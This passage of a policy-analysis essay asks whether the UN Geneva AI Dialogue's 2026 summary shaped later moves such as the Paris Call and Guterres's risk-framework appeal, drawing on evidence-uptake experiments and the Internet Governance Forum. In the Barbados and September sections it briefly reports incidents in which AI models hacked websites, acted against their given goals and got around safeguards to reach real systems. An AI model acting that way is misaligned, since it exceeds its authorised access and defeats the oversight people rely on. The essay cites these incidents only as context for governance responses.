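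Common themes are weak evidence of influence, as a short calculation shows. Suppose a researcher starts with a 20% chance that López and Tammsaar drew on the pillars, or odds of 1 to 4. If they did, any one common theme, such as capacity, has a 95% chance of appearing in their convergences. If they did not, the chance is still 90%, because capacity is so widely discussed. Each match multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Four matches raise the probability from 20% to only about 24%, even on the generous assumption that the matches are independent.

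A match on something distinctive, such as Al Mesmar and Bouverot's call for efficient data centres and renewable power, would be much stronger evidence. Suppose the chance of finding that call among the convergences was 40% if the UN co-chairs had used the pillars and 10% if they hadn't. Finding it would multiply the odds that they had used the pillars by four, raising the probability from 20% to 50%. But the convergences do not mention it, which lowers the probability to about 14% on the same assumptions.

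Al Mesmar and Bouverot do not mention human rights or children, the two subjects of the third UN convergence. They also leave out open-source software, one of the UN themes. The closest match in wording is between "beyond access" in the fourth pillar and "not access alone" in the first convergence, but by 2026 both developing countries and business groups were making that argument in Geneva.

The ITU shares the Dialogue's secretariat, so its staff could have carried ideas from one meeting to the other. The best way to find out whether they did would be to read planning documents or interview the staff. A note from a staff member asking to add a subject because of the pillars would be stronger evidence than all ten rows of the table.

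### From Geneva to New York

The UN's own summary has a better chance of affecting the next meeting, because the resolution requires the new co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, to take it into account. Governments have to agree on the common understandings before the review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027.

People who follow the process already use the summary as a starting point. CADE wrote that the summary sets the direction for the New York meeting. Joris de Mooij of the Center on International Cooperation called it a useful guide in September 2026 and advised the next co-chairs to consider both the points of agreement and the gaps it identifies.

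By November, de Mooij was emphasising a different source, the scientific panel. In the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), he quotes López and Tammsaar's admission that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", and recommends that the new co-chairs use the panel's work as a guide. The United Nations likewise writes on its page about the 2027 meeting that the panel's next annual report will inform the Dialogue.

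Neither the think tank's citations nor the organisers' plans show that a government has changed its position. The general idea of building on Geneva also predates the summary. In January 2026, the Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026*, which De Mooij also co-wrote, recommended using the months between the two meetings to consolidate areas of convergence.

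The New York meeting will allow a better test, because the four convergences omit transparency, accountability and human oversight. Three outcomes are worth watching for:

1. **The common understandings cover the same four areas and again omit these subjects.** This would suggest that the summary shaped the agenda, especially if delegates refer to the convergences when they argue about what to include.
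2. **Governments restore the missing subjects.** The summary would then have had little power to keep a popular subject out.
3. **Governments agree on something narrower, such as sharing computing power.** This would be hard to interpret, since access to AI was already popular before anyone wrote the summary.

Researchers should write down their predictions before the draft appears. Otherwise they will be tempted to count any similarity as influence and any difference as progress.

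### Two calls in November 2026

On 9 November 2026, governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron. Two weeks later in Bridgetown, Guterres asked UN member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by "independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. Both calls came soon after the Geneva summary, but other events explain them better.

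In *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, Goldberg interviews Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for technology, before the Bridgetown summit. Gill began his account of the summit's origins with incidents in which AI models had hacked into websites and acted against the goals people had given them. He then described the General Assembly in September, where 135 countries mentioned AI in their speeches, compared with nearly 50 in 2025. He also cited a call by Finland and Norway for control of frontier AI. He mentioned the Geneva process only to name the May 2027 Dialogue as a place to take the discussion further.

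Governments had given the same reasons in September. Karadeglija (2026) reports in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* that 20 countries, including Finland and Norway, issued a joint statement about AI systems that had got around safeguards and gained access to real computer systems. The countries wanted the UN to explore an international institution that could set standards and verify compliance, which goes well beyond the Geneva convergences.

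Guterres's list of what a framework should contain also differs from the convergences. Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* lists six elements: shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear safeguards and standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support to help countries implement them. Only the last has a close counterpart among the four convergences. He mentioned the July Dialogue, but described it as a meeting that had included 111 countries new to international discussions of AI.

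As evidence, Guterres cited the scientific panel's finding that safeguards were falling behind AI capabilities and added, "Safety must travel with the technology", according to Radio Generation's *UN chief warns AI development is outpacing safety regulations*. He had used nearly the same phrase in July, as UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* shows, before the co-chairs wrote their summary.

ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that the French presidency presented the Paris Call meeting as a continuation of talks between leaders and AI companies at the G7 summit in June. Signatories promised a common framework for evaluating models that would build on the work of the network of testing institutes. They also promised public results in a standard format and better warnings about serious incidents.

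Bletchley seems to have had a lasting, indirect effect here. The Paris signatories could assign work to a network because governments had spent three years staffing its institutes. A search of the Paris Call only for quotations from the 2023 summaries would miss this effect.

The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) opens by describing AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available". This might also remind readers of the UN's theme of safe, secure and trustworthy AI, but that phrase is too common to trace to Geneva. The US government used it in the title of an executive order in October 2023, and the UN General Assembly used it in a resolution the following March.

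It is not yet clear whether anyone will act on either call. Guterres leaves office at the end of December. By the close of the summit, he was asking governments to "begin discussions", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, had no objection to the contents of the Paris Call but said it would fail without regulators to follow it up.

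### What happened when mayors received research

An experiment can establish how often a text changes a decision, which tracing individual cases cannot do because researchers tend to pick the interesting ones. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira, Rao and Santini, 2021) reports two experiments involving 2,150 municipalities in Brazil.

In one experiment, researchers offered local officials the results of studies on programmes for young children. Officials were willing to give up raffle tickets for a valuable prize to see the findings, and they changed their estimates of a programme's effects after reading them. They gave more attention to large studies than to small ones.

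The other experiment measured policy decisions. The researchers randomly invited some mayors to a short session about sending taxpayers reminder letters, a cheap policy that had raised tax payments in earlier trials. More than a year later, they asked each municipality whether it sent such letters. Attending the session raised the probability of sending them by 10 percentage points, about a third more than in the comparison group. Many invited mayors did not attend, so the figure estimates the effect on those who attended because of the invitation.

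Ten extra municipalities in every hundred is a large effect for one short session, and because mayors were invited at random, it can't be explained by keener mayors choosing to attend. But the mayors learned about one well-tested policy that they could adopt themselves at little cost. A minister who reads that human rights must be considered throughout the AI life cycle does not learn what specific action to take. The Brazilian result is therefore more encouraging for an expert assessment that explains how well a particular safety test works than for a list of points of agreement.

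Even good evidence often goes unused. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) follows 73 trials that 30 American cities had run to improve their letters and other communications, and reports that the cities adopted the improved version in only 27% of cases. The strength of the results made little difference. Cities were much more likely to change a letter they already sent (67%) than to adopt a new letter (12%).

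This suggests that having an existing procedure matters at least as much for a chair's summary as good prose. The New York co-chairs must consider the Geneva summary. No comparable procedure existed for the Ten Pillars, so the ITU could only offer them.

The UN could run a small experiment of its own by offering a briefing on the summary to a randomly chosen half of its member states and comparing the two halves' proposals for New York. With only 193 states, though, the results would be hard to interpret. If 30% of the unbriefed states and 40% of the briefed ones proposed a particular measure, the difference would be about 1.5 times its standard error. A trial of that size would detect a true effect of ten points only about a third of the time. Diplomats also talk to each other, so the unbriefed states would soon hear what was in the briefing.

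### Twenty years of the Internet Governance Forum

The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) has tried to influence policy without negotiated texts for much longer than any AI forum. Governments agreed to create it in 2005 as a non-binding process with no power of oversight, and it has met every year since 2006. After each meeting, organisers now publish "messages" that summarise the main points, without asking participants to approve them.

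Critics complained early on that the discussions produced no concrete results. Jeremy Malcolm argued in *Multi-Stakeholder Governance and the Internet Governance Forum* (2008) that the forum lacked the structures to produce the recommendations its mandate allowed. In 2012 a UN working group asked for more tangible outputs, including documents showing where opinions converge and diverge. The messages are partly a response to that request.

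Supporters point to two results of the forum, neither of which depended much on the wording of a message. People who met there have set up national and regional versions of it in well over a hundred places. Supporters also credit the forum with helping to spread internet exchange points, where networks connect locally instead of sending traffic abroad. That claim is hard to test, because the Internet Society and others were running programmes to build exchange points at the same time.

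In December 2025 the General Assembly made the forum permanent. Governments evidently think it is worth having, but they could value its contacts and conversation without acting on its messages. The UN Dialogue may end up in a similar position, which would satisfy contributors who asked for it to continue but not those who wanted binding rules.

### Is more discussion the answer?

Aneja and Gupta think many AI harms have been discussed enough. They argue that researchers, civil society groups and international bodies had documented these harms long before the Geneva Dialogue, and that the main difficulty now is getting anyone to act. The UN cannot turn a dialogue into enforceable commitments. Powerful companies and governments already know what another accurate summary would contain, and they would remain free to ignore it.

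This argument is strongest where the obstacle is a conflict of interest. If a company profits from a harmful product, or a government wants to keep using facial recognition on protesters, better information will not change its decision. The mayors in Brazil had no such reason to resist reminder letters.

Defenders of the process expect it to work more slowly. De Mooij thinks the first Dialogue tested a format and found some convergence for the second to build on. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon described how advocates "soften up" officials by repeating a proposal for years, so that it is familiar and ready when a crisis makes politicians want to act. The incidents of 2026 could have been such a crisis, and governments turned to common testing, which ministers and companies had discussed at Bletchley three years earlier.

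This theory is plausible but too easy to confirm. Supporters can explain any delay by saying that softening up takes time, and can count almost any later policy as a success. They need to predict something that would not happen otherwise.

General Assembly speeches could be used to check whether the Dialogue raised governments' interest in AI. Delegations from 163 countries came to Geneva, and about 30 UN member states sent none. If the Dialogue had an effect, mentions of AI should have risen more between 2025 and 2026 among the countries that attended. A similar rise in both groups would suggest that news of the incidents was responsible. The comparison would be imperfect, since countries that sent a delegation may have been more interested to begin with. It would also test the meeting more than the summary, which came out only two weeks before the speeches.

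Aneja and Gupta criticize the Dialogue but credit it with bringing concerns about corporate power and developing countries' lack of capacity into a high-level forum, after years in which activists and academics had mostly discussed them among themselves. They therefore accept that it helped set the agenda, and disagree with the defenders mainly about whether that is enough.

They want the next Dialogue to separate questions that need more discussion from harms that researchers have already documented well. For the documented harms, the UN would set out what it expects of companies and governments, including mandatory disclosures and enforceable red lines. They also want regulators and campaigners to get practical tools, such as government procurement standards. These standards would be the easiest of the proposals to trace, because researchers can check whether they appear in a government's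 contracts before and after the meeting.
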